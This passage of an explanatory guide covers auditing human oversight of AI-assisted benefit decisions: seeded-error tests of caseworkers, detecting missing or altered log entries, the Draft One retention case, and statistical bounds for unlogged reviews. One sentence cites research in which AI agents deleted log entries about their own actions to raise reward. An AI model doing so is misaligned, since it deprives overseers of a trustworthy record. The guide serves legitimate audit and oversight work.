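| Reluctance to reject (c) | 0 | 1 |

The two reviewers are equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but B rejects an output only when it looks very suspicious, perhaps for the same reasons as the Polish counsellors. If B caught 50% of errors but wrongly rejected 16% of correct outputs, B's d′ would be only 1, and B would need better information or training.

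A higher catch rate isn't always better. If each rejection reverses the recommendation, A leaves 8 errors in place and creates 151 new ones. That makes 159 wrong decisions, compared with 47 for B and 50 with no review. If each rejection instead sends the case to a second caseworker, A's caution creates some extra work but protects many more tenants. The auditor therefore has to find out what happens after a rejection and how serious each kind of mistake is.

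The same distinction applies to the experiments. In the second agent study, participants did better with the specification than with the flowchart on both wrong answers (65% against 39%) and correct ones (100% against 92%). A greater readiness to reject answers could not explain both differences. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, the AI gave no correct answers, so f is unknown and nobody can tell whether participants missed the errors or noticed them but went along with the AI.

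### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

An ordinary log doesn't identify which outputs were wrong, so an auditor can't calculate h or f from it. Seeded-error testing avoids this problem because the tester knows which outputs are wrong. The EDPS and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens both suggest doing it regularly. The EDPS calls it "anomaly injections", and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls it mystery shopping, which the ICO's *Human review* also lists as an option. These suggestions are brief, so an organisation has to work out most of the procedure itself.

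The benefits agency would begin by choosing the errors, ideally from mistakes the system has made, such as counting a one-off payment as monthly income or using another person's tax record. Each test file must contain enough evidence for a competent caseworker to find the error. Otherwise, the agency could learn nothing about the caseworker from a miss. Before the test, two specialists should decide each file independently, and the agency should drop any on which they disagree. Ghanem recommends adding matched cases without errors. The agency can use these to measure the wrongful rejection rate and identify anyone who rejects everything that looks unusual.

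Next, the agency adds the test files to the normal queue at random times and spreads them across all its caseworkers. The files should look like any other case, and the caseworkers should have their usual workload. Test files with errors should be rare. If every third case contained an obvious error, caseworkers might become more suspicious, and the test would overestimate how many errors they normally catch.

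The agency also has to decide in advance what counts as a catch. A rejection that identifies the one-off payment clearly counts, as does correcting the income figure and approving the new recommendation. The agency should count rejections for unrelated reasons separately, because the caseworker may not have noticed the error.

The catch rate is the number of seeded errors caught divided by the number seeded. If caseworkers catch 42 of 60, the rate is 70%. An approximate 95% margin of error, where n is the number of seeded errors, is:

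1.96 × √[h × (1 − h) ÷ n]

Here the margin is about 12 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 82%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 323 seeded errors. The formula is unreliable when the result is close to 0% or 100%. If caseworkers catch all 60 errors, the formula gives a margin of zero, but they might still miss up to about 5% of such errors in the long run. This upper limit comes from a common rule of thumb, 3 ÷ n, which here is 3 ÷ 60.

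The formula also assumes that the results are independent, which is unlikely when the same caseworker handles several test files. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, the variance in participants' scores was about 2.6 times what chance would produce if all participants were equally good. If the benefits agency's caseworkers differ as much and six of them review ten seeded errors each, the 60 results contain about as much information as 23 independent ones, and the margin grows from 12 points to about 19. Spreading the errors across more caseworkers would reduce the margin.

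### When seeded errors are easier than real ones

Reviewers may be better at finding errors that a tester invented than those the AI makes itself. A tester might enter an absurdly high income, while the system's own mistakes tend to look plausible. Ghanem proposes a ratio, ρ, to measure the difference:

ρ = miss rate on the AI's own errors ÷ miss rate on independently seeded errors

If caseworkers miss 30% of the seeded errors and 45% of the system's own errors, ρ is 1.5. The seeded test alone would give a catch rate of 70%, but the rate for the system's own errors is 55%. Ghanem recommends calculating ρ separately for each type of error, with confidence intervals, because reviewers may share the AI's blind spots on some types but not others.

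To measure ρ, the agency needs a set of the system's own errors. It could take them from the sample that specialists re-decided to estimate the AI's error rate, remove the tenants' details, and give the cases to caseworkers who haven't seen them before. It could use these errors as test material from the start, but it would then learn only about the kinds of mistake that the specialists could find.

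### Keeping tests away from real people

If the agency planted a wrong refusal in a real tenant's case and the caseworker missed it, the tenant could lose their housing support. The EDPS recommends injecting anomalies only where doing so doesn't affect individuals or harm the reviewers' performance. The agency should therefore use fictional tenants, or closed cases with all identifying details changed. A hidden marker should stop the mailing and payment systems from acting on any decision in a test case, and someone should check that the marker works before the first test case enters the queue.

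The test can also harm real tenants indirectly. Sixty test files at nine minutes each take nine hours away from real cases, so the agency should give caseworkers extra time. Caseworkers who suspect that a file is a test may start rejecting correct recommendations. If the override rate on real cases jumps during the test, the agency should pause and find out why. It can tell staff that it occasionally runs tests, without saying which files are involved, and promise not to punish individual misses.

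### Applying today's results to past reviews

An auditor can apply a catch rate measured this month to last year's decisions only if the staff, workload, interface and AI were comparable.

Experience made a large difference in the mammogram experiment, so a team that has lost its senior caseworkers may now catch fewer errors than it used to. A team that now has nine minutes per case may catch more than it did last winter, when it had three. Interface changes can also affect how many errors a team catches, for example if the agency has since moved the payslips onto the approval screen.

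Reviewers' catch rate can change when the AI changes, even if the AI's overall error rate stays the same, because the new version may make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose caseworkers catch 90% of errors that involve the wrong person's tax record, but only 40% of those that involve one-off payments. If the current system makes the two equally often, the overall catch rate is 65%. If one-off payments caused four-fifths of last year's errors, the same caseworkers would have caught only 50% of that year's errors. An auditor who knows the old mix can adjust the catch rate this way, but only if the test covered every important type of error. Ghanem recommends measuring ρ again whenever the model changes.

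Rosters, payroll records, software release notes and old training screenshots can help an auditor establish whether last year's conditions were similar to today's. If they were different, the result may still support a conclusion in one direction. If today's caseworkers have more experience, more time and a clearer screen, and still catch only half of the same kinds of errors, last year's probably did no better. A good result under these improved conditions would not show that last year's caseworkers also did well.

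Even under identical conditions, the test gives a rate for a group of reviews and can't establish whether user 0417 properly reviewed case 2291.

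## How can an auditor find what is missing from a log?

An auditor cannot tell from a log alone whether it is complete. If the benefits agency's log contains sign-offs for 8,200 cases, it looks the same whether the agency made 8,200 decisions that year or 10,000. To find out what is missing, the auditor needs a count of all decisions from a source independent of the log.

The agency's description of its own logging is no substitute for checking the log itself. Driouich and colleagues built a tool that checks organisations' questionnaire answers for compliance faults. In a test on nine AI systems, it correctly identified every retention fault by comparing the period each organisation stated with the legal minimum of six months. An agency that stated twelve months but lost a fifth of its entries would pass this check.

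### Matching sign-offs to letters and payments

The benefits agency sends a letter for every decision, so the auditor can start from the mailing system. Payment records would not be enough, because a refused tenant receives no payment, but they provide a check on the letters, since every new payment should have an award letter. The matching could go like this:

1. The auditor lists every decision letter from the year and removes reminders and reprints, which leaves 10,000 decisions.
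2. The log contains 8,350 sign-off entries. Of these, 100 are second clicks on the same case and 50 concern applications that tenants withdrew before any decision, which leaves 8,200.
3. The auditor matches the two lists by case number and finds a sign-off for 8,070 letters.
4. The auditor searches for the other 1,930 under old case numbers and batch approvals, and finds 130 more sign-offs. The remaining 1,800 decisions have none.

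Subtracting the 8,350 log entries from the 10,000 letters would have given 1,650 unlogged decisions. The correct number is 1,800, because 150 of the entries don't record a separate decision.

Comparing letters with log entries works as a test only if the letters are independent of the log. If the mailing system printed a letter only after receiving a sign-off entry, a decision that bypassed the log would have no letter either, and the two lists would still match. The auditor should therefore find out what triggers a letter, and prefer counts that outsiders keep. A bank has its own record of the agency's payments, and a software supplier that charges for each recommendation will have counted them.

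An auditor can find decisions without a sign-off only by starting from the letters and checking each one against the log. Working from the log to the letters can expose a different problem, sign-offs that belong to no real decision. *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, by Kostakis Bouzoukas in The Regulatory Review, proposes a drill in which a team has a limited time, perhaps 72 hours, to reconstruct one recent case from its records, including the input, the output, any human edits and the software version in force. For the same reason, the auditor should pick that case from the letters, not from the log.

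### Breaks in numbering and silent periods

Many systems number their log entries. If the numbers jump from 5,310 to 5,342, 31 entries are unaccounted for. Somebody may have deleted them, but many databases also use up a number when a transaction fails, so the auditor should find out whether gaps of this size are normal. An event that the software never recorded leaves no gap, because it was never given a number. Deleting the most recent entries leaves no gap either, so the auditor also needs the highest number from another source, such as a backup.

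Long silences can reveal an outage. The agency's 8,200 sign-offs, spread over about 250 working days of 7.5 hours, come to about 4.4 an hour. If they arrived independently and at a steady rate, the probability of none in a given period of t hours would be:

P(no entries) = e^(−4.4 × t)

For a three-hour silence, this probability is about two in a million. Real silences are much more common because caseworkers attend meetings and approve cases in batches, so the formula is useful only for choosing which periods to examine. If the caseworkers were logged in and opening documents during that time, and letters followed for the same cases, the logging service probably failed. If nobody was logged in, the staff may have been at a training day. Designers can make silences easier to interpret by having the software write an entry every minute, even when nothing happens.

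### Comparing clocks and finding late entries

If the mailing system's clock was eight minutes slow, a refusal letter it recorded as sent at 14:00 went out at 14:08. A sign-off logged at 14:05 would then have come three minutes before the letter, even though the timestamps make the review seem too late.

To measure the difference between two clocks, the auditor needs events that both systems recorded, such as a request sent from the case software to the mailing system. The auditor should compare many of these events, because a delay could distort any one of them, and repeat the comparison for different months, because clocks drift. A difference of exactly one hour that appears in spring and disappears in autumn is almost certainly due to daylight saving time.

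Entries that somebody added later are harder to spot, because they fill the gaps the auditor is looking for. A database often stores both the time of an event and the time it saved the entry. If a sign-off is dated 12 March but the database saved it on 3 September, a week after the auditor announced a visit, the entry is very little evidence of a review in March. An old backup can also reveal a late entry. If the June backup contains other sign-offs from March but not this one, either somebody added it after that backup or the backup was faulty.

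A late save can have an innocent cause, such as a laptop that lost its connection and uploaded the day's sign-offs that evening. The auditor should count late entries separately from timely ones and find out what created them.

### Estimating the total when no full count exists

Some organisations have no complete list of their decisions. Suppose another benefits agency lets its local offices send their own letters and keeps no central count. Its sign-off log contains 8,000 decisions, and its archive of scanned case papers contains 6,000. The auditor matches the two and finds 5,000 decisions in both.

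Capture-recapture can estimate the total from these three numbers. Ecologists use it to estimate fish populations by marking some fish, releasing them and checking what share of a later catch is marked. Chandra Sekar and Deming applied the same reasoning to incomplete registers of births and deaths in *On a Method of Estimating Birth and Death Rates and the Extent of Registration* (1949).

The archive contains 5,000 of the 8,000 logged decisions, or 62.5%. If it also contains 62.5% of all decisions, its 6,000 decisions imply a total of 6,000 ÷ 0.625, or 9,600. In general, with n₁ decisions in one record, n₂ in the other and m in both:

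estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 8,000 × 6,000 ÷ 5,000 = 9,600

| | In the archive | Not in the archive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the sign-off log | 5,000 | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| Not in the log | 1,000 | 600 (estimated) | 1,600 |
| Total | 6,000 | 3,600 | 9,600 |

The auditor has seen 9,000 different decisions and estimates that another 600 are in neither record. The approximate standard error is:

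√[n₁ × n₂ × (n₁ − m) × (n₂ − m) ÷ m³]

Here it is about 34, which gives a 95% range of roughly 9,530 to 9,670. This range accounts only for random variation, and it is far too narrow if the records are not independent.

Independence means that a decision's presence in the log makes it neither more nor less likely to be in the archive. That often fails in an office. A careful caseworker may sign off on screen and scan the papers, while a rushed one does neither. The overlap is then larger than independence would produce, so the estimate is too low. The opposite can happen if staff scan papers mainly when the sign-off screen is down. The odds ratio, θ, measures how much higher the odds of being in the archive are for logged decisions than for unlogged ones:

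decisions in neither record = θ × 3,000 × 1,000 ÷ 5,000 = 600 × θ

| Odds ratio (θ) | Decisions in neither record | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300 | 9,300 |
| 1 (independent) | 600 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 10,200 |
| 4 | 2,400 | 11,400 |

All four totals fit the auditor's three numbers equally well, so the auditor cannot determine θ from those numbers alone. The problem is worst when some decisions could not have entered either record. If the agency also decided 1,400 cases entirely on paper and never scanned them, the estimate would still be 9,600 when the true total was 11,000.

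Chandra Sekar and Deming recommended dividing the population into groups of similar members and making a separate estimate for each group. The auditor could group the records by office and type of application, which would remove the dependence caused by differences between the groups. A third record, such as telephone calls, would let the auditor measure some of the remaining dependence, but only with further assumptions.

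Matching errors also bias the estimate. If the auditor misses 250 of the 5,000 matches because of mistyped case numbers, the estimated total rises to about 10,105, which includes about 500 decisions that never existed. Even a perfect estimate gives only the number of unseen decisions, not which ones they were or how well anyone reviewed them.

### How hashes expose later changes

Matching can find missing entries, but an entry that is present may have been changed since it was recorded. An auditor can detect a change by comparing the entry's current hash, a short code computed from its contents, with one saved when it was recorded. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a different entry with the same hash.

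Storing a hash beside each entry achieves little, because anyone who can rewrite the entry can also recompute its hash. A hash chain links the entries together:

1. The software hashes the first entry to get h₁.
2. It joins h₁ to the second entry and hashes the result to get h₂.
3. It continues in the same way, so that hₙ = hash(hₙ₋₁ + entry n).

If someone alters or deletes the second entry, h₂ and every later hash no longer match. Haber and Stornetta proposed linking records this way in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), so that even the company running a time-stamping service could not backdate a document unnoticed.

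An administrator with full control of the log could still recompute the whole chain. To expose this, the agency can send the latest hash to an outsider, such as its regulator, every evening. The administrator cannot change the regulator's copy, so the hash of a rewritten chain will not match it. This protects entries only after a hash covering them has left the agency, so an administrator who at noon deletes an entry made that morning can rebuild the day's chain before evening without leaving a mismatch.

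Checking one entry in a long chain can require recomputing thousands of hashes. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. Merkle described it in *A Digital Signature Based on a Conventional Encryption Function* (1987) as part of a method for signing messages. For four sign-offs, A, B, C and D, it works as follows:

1. The software hashes each sign-off separately.
2. It joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, then does the same for C and D.
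3. It joins these two new hashes and hashes them once more to get a single code, the root.

Suppose the regulator holds the root and the auditor wants to check C. The agency supplies C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D, combines that with the hash for A and B, and compares the final hash with the root. The auditor doesn't need to see the other tenants' entries. For 8,200 sign-offs, the agency would have to supply at most 14 hashes.

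Crosby and Wallach adapted the Merkle tree to growing logs in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). In their design, a logging service can also prove that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. They stress that somebody has to request these proofs regularly, because tampering goes unnoticed if nobody checks for it.

None of these methods can detect an event that never entered the log. If the software failed to save 1,800 sign-offs, it computed no hashes for them, and the chain for the remaining 8,200 is unbroken. The methods also can't detect an entry that was false when the software recorded it. If a colleague used the caseworker's account to approve case 2291, the entry shows the caseworker's name, and its hash is valid. An agency could make omissions easier to find by printing each sign-off's entry number on the decision letter. A tenant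 whose letter had no number, or a number that led to another case, would then have evidence of the gap that the agency doesn't control.

Hashes of short, predictable entries also need extra protection. Someone who knows a case number and the format of the entries can hash "approved" and "rejected" versions and see which one matches. Adding a secret random value to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

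### A fault or concealment?

Once the auditor has a list of the 1,800 unlogged decisions, the pattern among them may suggest a cause. The auditor can compare the share of missing sign-offs by caseworker, date, outcome and software release. A software fault tends to begin and end with a release and to affect everyone who used that release. A gap that affects only one caseworker, or only decisions that tenants later overturned on appeal, needs a different explanation.

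Simple comparisons can mislead. Suppose the agency refused 3,000 applications and granted 7,000. Sign-offs are missing for 900 of the refusals (30%) and 900 of the awards (13%), as if somebody had been hiding refusals. But the agency introduced a new approval screen during the year, and mostly used it for cases that ended in refusal:

| | Refusals without a sign-off | Awards without a sign-off |
|---|---|---|
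| New screen | 750 of 1,500 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Old screen | 150 of 1,500 (10%) | 650 of 6,500 (10%) |
| All decisions | 900 of 3,000 (30%) | 900 of 7,000 (13%) |

On each screen, refusals and awards are equally likely to lack a sign-off. The new screen apparently loses half of the sign-offs made on it, and refusals are missing more sign-offs because more of them went through that screen. The auditor can test this by signing off a few fictional cases on the new screen and checking whether the entries appear in the log.

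Other patterns are harder to explain as a fault. An entry that exists in a backup but not in the current log must have disappeared after the software saved it. If the database also kept the deletion command, the auditor can find out which account issued it. Gaps that begin the day after a complaint also deserve attention, because a fault is a less likely explanation for that timing.

Even these patterns seldom prove intent. The deletion may have come from an automatic script an administrator set up years earlier, and the caseworker with the most gaps may work in the office with the worst network. An auditor who checks 40 caseworkers with a test that wrongly flags 5% of normal ones should expect to flag two people who did nothing unusual. Faults are also common, and if they cause gaps 20 times as often as concealment does, a gap with a pattern five times as likely to appear under concealment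 as under a fault is still four times as likely to be a fault.

A person who wants to hide something can also imitate a fault by deleting entries at random. A real fault can become concealment if managers learn about it and leave it in place because the missing records would embarrass them. An auditor cannot tell from the log alone whether a manager never heard about the broken screen or ignored three reports of it, and would need emails, error reports and interviews to find out. The Regulatory Review sensibly treats a failed proof drill as a sign of a weak control that the organisation should repair and test again, not as proof of wrongdoing.

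### Draft One: records not kept by design

Sometimes no one has the records because the product never stored them. Axon, an American maker of police body cameras, sells Draft One, which drafts a police report from the audio recorded by an officer's camera. The officer edits the draft and signs to confirm that the report is accurate. An auditor would need to compare the draft with the signed report to find out what the officer corrected.

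The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, found in 2025 that Draft One did not save its first draft or any later version. Officers pasted the text into their report, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. After that, anyone trying to tell the software's sentences from the officer's own had only the officer's memory to rely on.

Axon's statements support this finding. EFF quotes the company as saying "we don't store the original draft and that's by design". Axon's product page advertised a history of each use, including the officer's sign-off, "without storing the draft itself". In a reply to questions about Draft One, Axon said its safeguards make the use of AI visible at every stage and create "multiple layers of accountability". A history of use can show who generated a draft and who signed it, but not whether the officer corrected anything.

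Some police departments could not list the reports that officers had written with Draft One. According to EFF, the records manager in Palm Beach County found them by searching for the product's name, but the police in Lafayette could not isolate theirs because their policy did not require reports to disclose the use of AI. A sergeant in Frederick told Axon that the department could isolate reports while automatic disclosure was on, but not after turning it off. The disclosure was meant for readers, but departments also relied on it to identify and count the reports.

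Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes software that compares drafts with the reports officers submit, removes personal information and keeps summaries of the changes for up to seven years, unless the police department asks for earlier deletion. These summaries could indicate what officers generally correct, but an auditor would probably struggle to match one to a particular report because the software removes names, dates and addresses.

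California then required police to keep the first draft under Senate Bill 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under section 13663 of the California Penal Code, a police agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report. For the same period, it must keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage used to produce the report. The officer must also sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true.

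EFF pointed out that unless Axon changed the product, departments would have to save the drafts themselves or stop using it. *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025), a Californian public radio report from KVPR, found that the Fresno police already had an audit trail but were still working with their supplier on how to store first drafts. Axon told KVPR that it would comply with the law. PORAC, a police lobbying group, said the original bill would have required agencies to keep every AI-generated draft and interim version, and that it had pressed for the narrower rule.

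Axon has since added a way to keep the first draft. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the setting is off by default so that the software doesn't store drafts before a department has updated its policies. A Californian department that leaves it off must preserve the drafts in some other way. Departments can also have drafts deleted along with the footage, but this would break the Californian rule if they kept the report for longer, so Axon advises them to leave automatic deletion off in that case. The software logs deletions of drafts and changes to the retention settings, so an auditor can at least find out whether and when somebody switched retention off.

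According to the guide, an officer can copy up to half of a draft, in pieces of 250 characters, before the software asks for a signature. If an auditor finds a request for a draft but no signature, the officer may still have copied part of the text.

An auditor who has the first draft can compare it with the signed report to see what changed. If the two are identical, the officer may have skipped the review or found nothing to correct. Axon doesn't keep the edited versions in between. It also doesn't store the details that officers type or dictate before the software writes the draft, although the audit trail records whether an officer dictated any. If the first draft mentions a knife that nobody on the recording mentions, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the officer supplied that detail or the software made it up.

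## How far can findings from logged decisions be extended to unlogged ones?

Suppose the benefits agency's auditor examines a random sample of 200 of the 8,200 logged decisions and judges that 180 had an adequate review. The auditor can then estimate that 90% of the logged decisions were adequately reviewed. This estimate doesn't cover all 10,000 decisions, because none of the sample came from the 1,800 without a sign-off. Under *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), an auditing standard from the UK's Financial Reporting Council, auditors who divide a population into groups can project a sample's result only to the group they drew it from. To conclude anything about the other 1,800 decisions, the auditor needs either an assumption about them or evidence from them.

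### Three assumptions about missing sign-offs

In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when a researcher can ignore whatever caused data to be missing. Statisticians now usually distinguish three categories of missing data, which the textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* credits to Rubin.

Sign-offs are *missing completely at random* if every decision had the same chance of losing its entry. A faulty network connection that occasionally drops an entry, regardless of who made the decision, would come close. The logged decisions are like a random sample of all decisions in this case, so the auditor can apply the 90% to all 10,000.

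Few causes of missing records are completely neutral. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), a paper on logs for AI agents, notes that several published designs save audit records separately from the action, or let work continue when logging fails. A badly timed crash then loses the record. If a benefits system works this way and crashes mostly on busy days, most of the lost records will come from days when caseworkers have the least time to read.

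*Missing at random* is a weaker assumption than its name suggests. The chance of losing an entry may differ between cases, but only according to facts that the auditor knows about every case. The agency's new approval screen is an example, because it lost half of its sign-offs while the old screen lost a tenth. Suppose the new screen also hid the payslips behind an extra menu, so that fewer of the reviews on it were adequate:

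| | All decisions | Logged | Adequate among logged | Unlogged | Adequate among unlogged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New screen | 2,000 | 1,000 | 360 (36%) | 1,000 | 360 (36%) |
| Old screen | 8,000 | 7,200 | 7,020 (97.5%) | 800 | 780 (97.5%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,200 | 7,380 (90%) | 1,800 | 1,140 (63%) |

On each screen, logged and unlogged decisions were equally likely to have had an adequate review. The auditor can therefore estimate the share for each screen from its logged decisions, and weight the two by the number of decisions made on each:

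0.2 × 36% + 0.8 × 97.5% = 85.2%

The unweighted 90% is too high because the new screen handled 20% of all decisions but only 12% of the logged ones.

Sign-offs are *missing not at random* if the chance that an entry is missing depends on the quality of the review, even after the auditor accounts for every known fact. *Causal Quantile Treatment Effects with missing data by double-sampling* (2023) notes that this dependence can be direct or run through another factor. A supervisor who deletes the records of poor reviews creates a direct dependence. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) cites research in which AI agents similarly deleted log entries about their own actions, sometimes without being asked, when doing so raised their reward.

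### The hurried caseworker

An indirect link between missing records and skipped assessments is probably the more common problem with sign-offs. The same caseworker usually assesses the case and records the sign-off within the same few minutes, so a caseworker in a hurry may skip both.

The table above can also describe this situation if "new screen" is changed to "hurried" and "old screen" to "unhurried", with the same numbers. The true share of adequate reviews is still 85.2%. But the software stores which screen a caseworker used and not whether they were in a hurry, so the auditor can no longer weight the two groups and sees only that 90% of the logged decisions had an adequate review.

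If the auditor knows how many letters each caseworker sent each day, they can use that count as a proxy for hurry and compare logged and unlogged decisions from equally busy days. This makes the assumption that records are missing at random more plausible, although some caseworkers will still be more hurried than others on the same day.

Unlogged reviews could also be better than logged ones. If the approval screen logs people out after fifteen minutes without a click, a caseworker who spends twenty minutes reading the payslips may lose the log entry, while one who approves at once will not. It is impossible to tell from the logged decisions alone whether the unlogged reviews were better, worse or the same. The National Academies' *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) warns that conclusions from incomplete data rest on "subjective, untestable assumptions"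 about the missing values, and that people who use common methods are not always aware of these assumptions.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, considers "missing at random" rarely credible for observational data, as opposed to data from a well-run experiment. An audit log is observational. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, found that researchers had used the term inconsistently. An auditor who relies on the assumption should therefore write it out in full, for example, "among cases on the same screen and equally busy days, caseworkers reviewed as well when they left no sign-off as when they left one." Readers who know the office can then judge whether they believe it.

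### Bounds that assume nothing

The auditor can avoid all these assumptions by reporting a range. The share of adequate reviews in the population combines the shares in the two groups:

population share = 0.82 × logged share + 0.18 × unlogged share

The logged share is about 90%. The unlogged share is unknown, but it must be between 0% and 100%:

- If every unlogged review was inadequate, the population share is 0.82 × 90% = 73.8%.
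- If every unlogged review was adequate, it is 73.8% + 18% = 91.8%.

These are worst-case bounds, which Manski proposed in 1989 as a starting point for research with missing data. Economists call the approach partial identification because the data narrow the answer to a range, not a single value. Researchers can't get an exact figure from a survey with missing responses unless they make untestable assumptions, but Horowitz and Manski (1995) showed that they can still calculate bounds.

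The range is 18 percentage points wide because 18% of decisions have no sign-off, so examining more logged cases cannot narrow it. If the auditor examined all 8,200 and found that exactly 90% were adequate, the range would still run from 73.8% to 91.8%.

Election polls are an extreme example. In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) re-examined a summer 2024 poll that 1,532 American voters answered, about 1.4% of those the pollsters tried to reach. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of about 2.5 points. Without assuming anything about the people who didn't answer, they estimated his support at 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. The margin would have been the same with an unlimited number of respondents at that response rate.

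Many researchers dislike worst-case bounds because they can produce ranges like that. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similarly cautious approach in 1954 but later played it down because the possible errors it gave were too large to be useful. The bounds are more informative for the benefits agency, where 82% of decisions have a sign-off. They rule out claims that caseworkers adequately reviewed 95% of decisions or neglected half.

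### Adding sampling uncertainty

The bounds treat 90% as exact, but it comes from only 200 cases. A Wilson interval allows for this. With n cases in the sample, a share p of them adequate, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

With p = 0.9 and n = 200, the interval runs from 85.1% to 93.4%. Putting its lower end into the lower bound and its upper end into the upper bound gives:

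- 0.82 × 85.1% = 69.7%
- 0.82 × 93.4% + 18% = 94.6%

The range has grown from 18 points to about 25. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, showed that this is slightly wider than it needs to be. When the range is wide, the true share cannot be near both ends, so the auditor has to guard against sampling error in only one direction. Using z = 1.645 narrows the range to between 70.5% and 94.2%. The improvement is small because most of the width comes from the missing records.

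### How different would the unlogged cases have to be?

Between assuming nothing and assuming that unlogged cases are just like logged ones, there are many intermediate positions. A sensitivity analysis works out the result for several of them. Dominitz and Manski do this for polls by limiting how far the people who didn't answer may differ from those who did. For the benefits agency, leaving sampling uncertainty aside, the results are:

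| Assumption about unlogged reviews | Unlogged share adequate | Population share adequate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 73.8% to 91.8% |
| No better than logged ones | 0% to 90% | 73.8% to 90.0% |
| No better, and at most 30 points worse | 60% to 90% | 84.6% to 90.0% |
| No better, and at most 10 points worse | 80% to 90% | 88.2% to 90.0% |
| The same as logged ones | 90% | 90.0% |

Each row gives a more precise answer than the one above it, but it rests on an assumption that fewer people will accept. Manski calls this the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". Nothing in the log justifies a limit of 10 points rather than 30, so the auditor should explain the choice.

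Working backwards is often more useful. Suppose the agency has promised its regulator that at least 85% of decisions will get an adequate review. The population share reaches 85% only if the unlogged share is at least:

(85% − 73.8%) ÷ 0.18 = 62%

The question is now whether caseworkers adequately reviewed at least 62% of the cases without a sign-off. A manager who says the missing records "make no difference" is in effect claiming that caseworkers met that threshold.

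Knowing why some entries are missing can also narrow the bounds. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), a study of HIV in Malawi, assumes that some test results are missing for reasons unrelated to HIV status and makes no such assumption about the rest. Suppose a server failure destroyed the sign-offs for all 600 decisions made on certain days, which were otherwise ordinary. The other 9,400 decisions then represent the whole year, and only 1,200 of them are unlogged. The bounds become 7,380 ÷ 9,400 = 78.5% and 8,580 ÷ 9,400 = 91.3%.

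The auditor has to be stricter than the HIV researchers about which causes of missing data count as unrelated to the outcome. The researchers included careless data collection, which is reasonable because a fieldworker's carelessness doesn't affect whether a villager has HIV. The auditor can't include it, because a caseworker's carelessness strongly affects whether they reviewed a case properly.

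Nearly complete records for part of the caseload may also help. Suppose even case numbers went to a server that lost 6% of sign-offs and odd ones to a server that lost 30%. The auditor finds adequate reviews in 88% of the logged even cases and 92.7% of the logged odd ones. The worst-case bounds are 82.7% to 88.7% for the even cases and 64.9% to 94.9% for the odd ones. Since the last digit of a case number is unrelated to review quality, the true share should be about the same in both halves, and so must lie in both ranges. The share for the whole year is therefore between 82.7% and 88.7%, the range for the even cases. Manski describes the same method with patients of different doctors, but it is harder to believe that those groups are alike, as it would be for two benefit offices with different managers.

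### Drawing a sample of unlogged cases

Evidence from the unlogged cases is better than any of these assumptions. Suppose the auditor draws 100 of the 1,800 at random and tries to reconstruct each review from other records. The auditor finds that 50 reviews were adequate and 30 were inadequate, and has too little evidence to judge the other 20.

The unlogged share is then at least 50%, if all 20 undetermined reviews were inadequate, and at most 70%, if all were adequate. For the population, this gives:

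- lower end: 0.82 × 90% + 0.18 × 50% = 82.8%
- upper end: 0.82 × 90% + 0.18 × 70% = 86.4%

Examining a hundred cases reduced the range from 18 points to 3.6 and undermined the agency's preferred assumption. Even if all 20 undetermined reviews were adequate, the share of adequate reviews in unlogged cases would be 70%, well below the 90% for logged cases. Reporting 90% for the whole population would overstate the share of adequate reviews by 3.6 to 7.2 points, or 360 to 720 decisions.

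Statisticians call this method double sampling. According to *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017), Jerzy Neyman devised it in 1938, and Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz applied it to surveys in 1946. Their surveyors posted a questionnaire, then sent interviewers to a random sample of the people who had not replied. Hansen and Hurwitz assumed the interviewers would reach everyone they looked for. Coppock and colleagues dropped that assumption and applied worst-case bounds to cases still missing after the follow-up, as the auditor does here with the 20.

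The method depends on drawing the unlogged cases at random. If the auditor picks the 100 unlogged cases with the thickest files, the result will probably be too favourable, because a thick file may be a sign of careful review. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) adds that no group of cases should be systematically impossible to follow up. If one office shredded its papers, the auditor must keep that office's cases in the draw and count them as undetermined.

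Double sampling also requires that a case would get the same result whether the auditor obtained it in the first round or in the follow-up, which Coppock and colleagues call outcome stability. An auditor could easily violate this requirement by being more suspicious of a case because its sign-off is missing, or by accepting a telephone record as proof of a careful review in one group but not the other. One remedy is to have the same people judge both samples from the same kinds of evidence, with the sign-off entries hidden so they don't know which group a case belongs to.

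### The uncertainty that remains

Both samples are still subject to chance. The Wilson interval for 50 out of 100 begins at 40.4%, which is 9.6 points below the estimate, and the one for 180 out of 200 begins 4.9 points below its estimate. After weighting by the size of each group, these distances are 1.7 and 4.1 points. The two samples are independent and unlikely to err badly in the same direction at once, so the auditor combines the distances by squaring, adding and taking the root:

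√(1.7² + 4.1²) = 4.4 points

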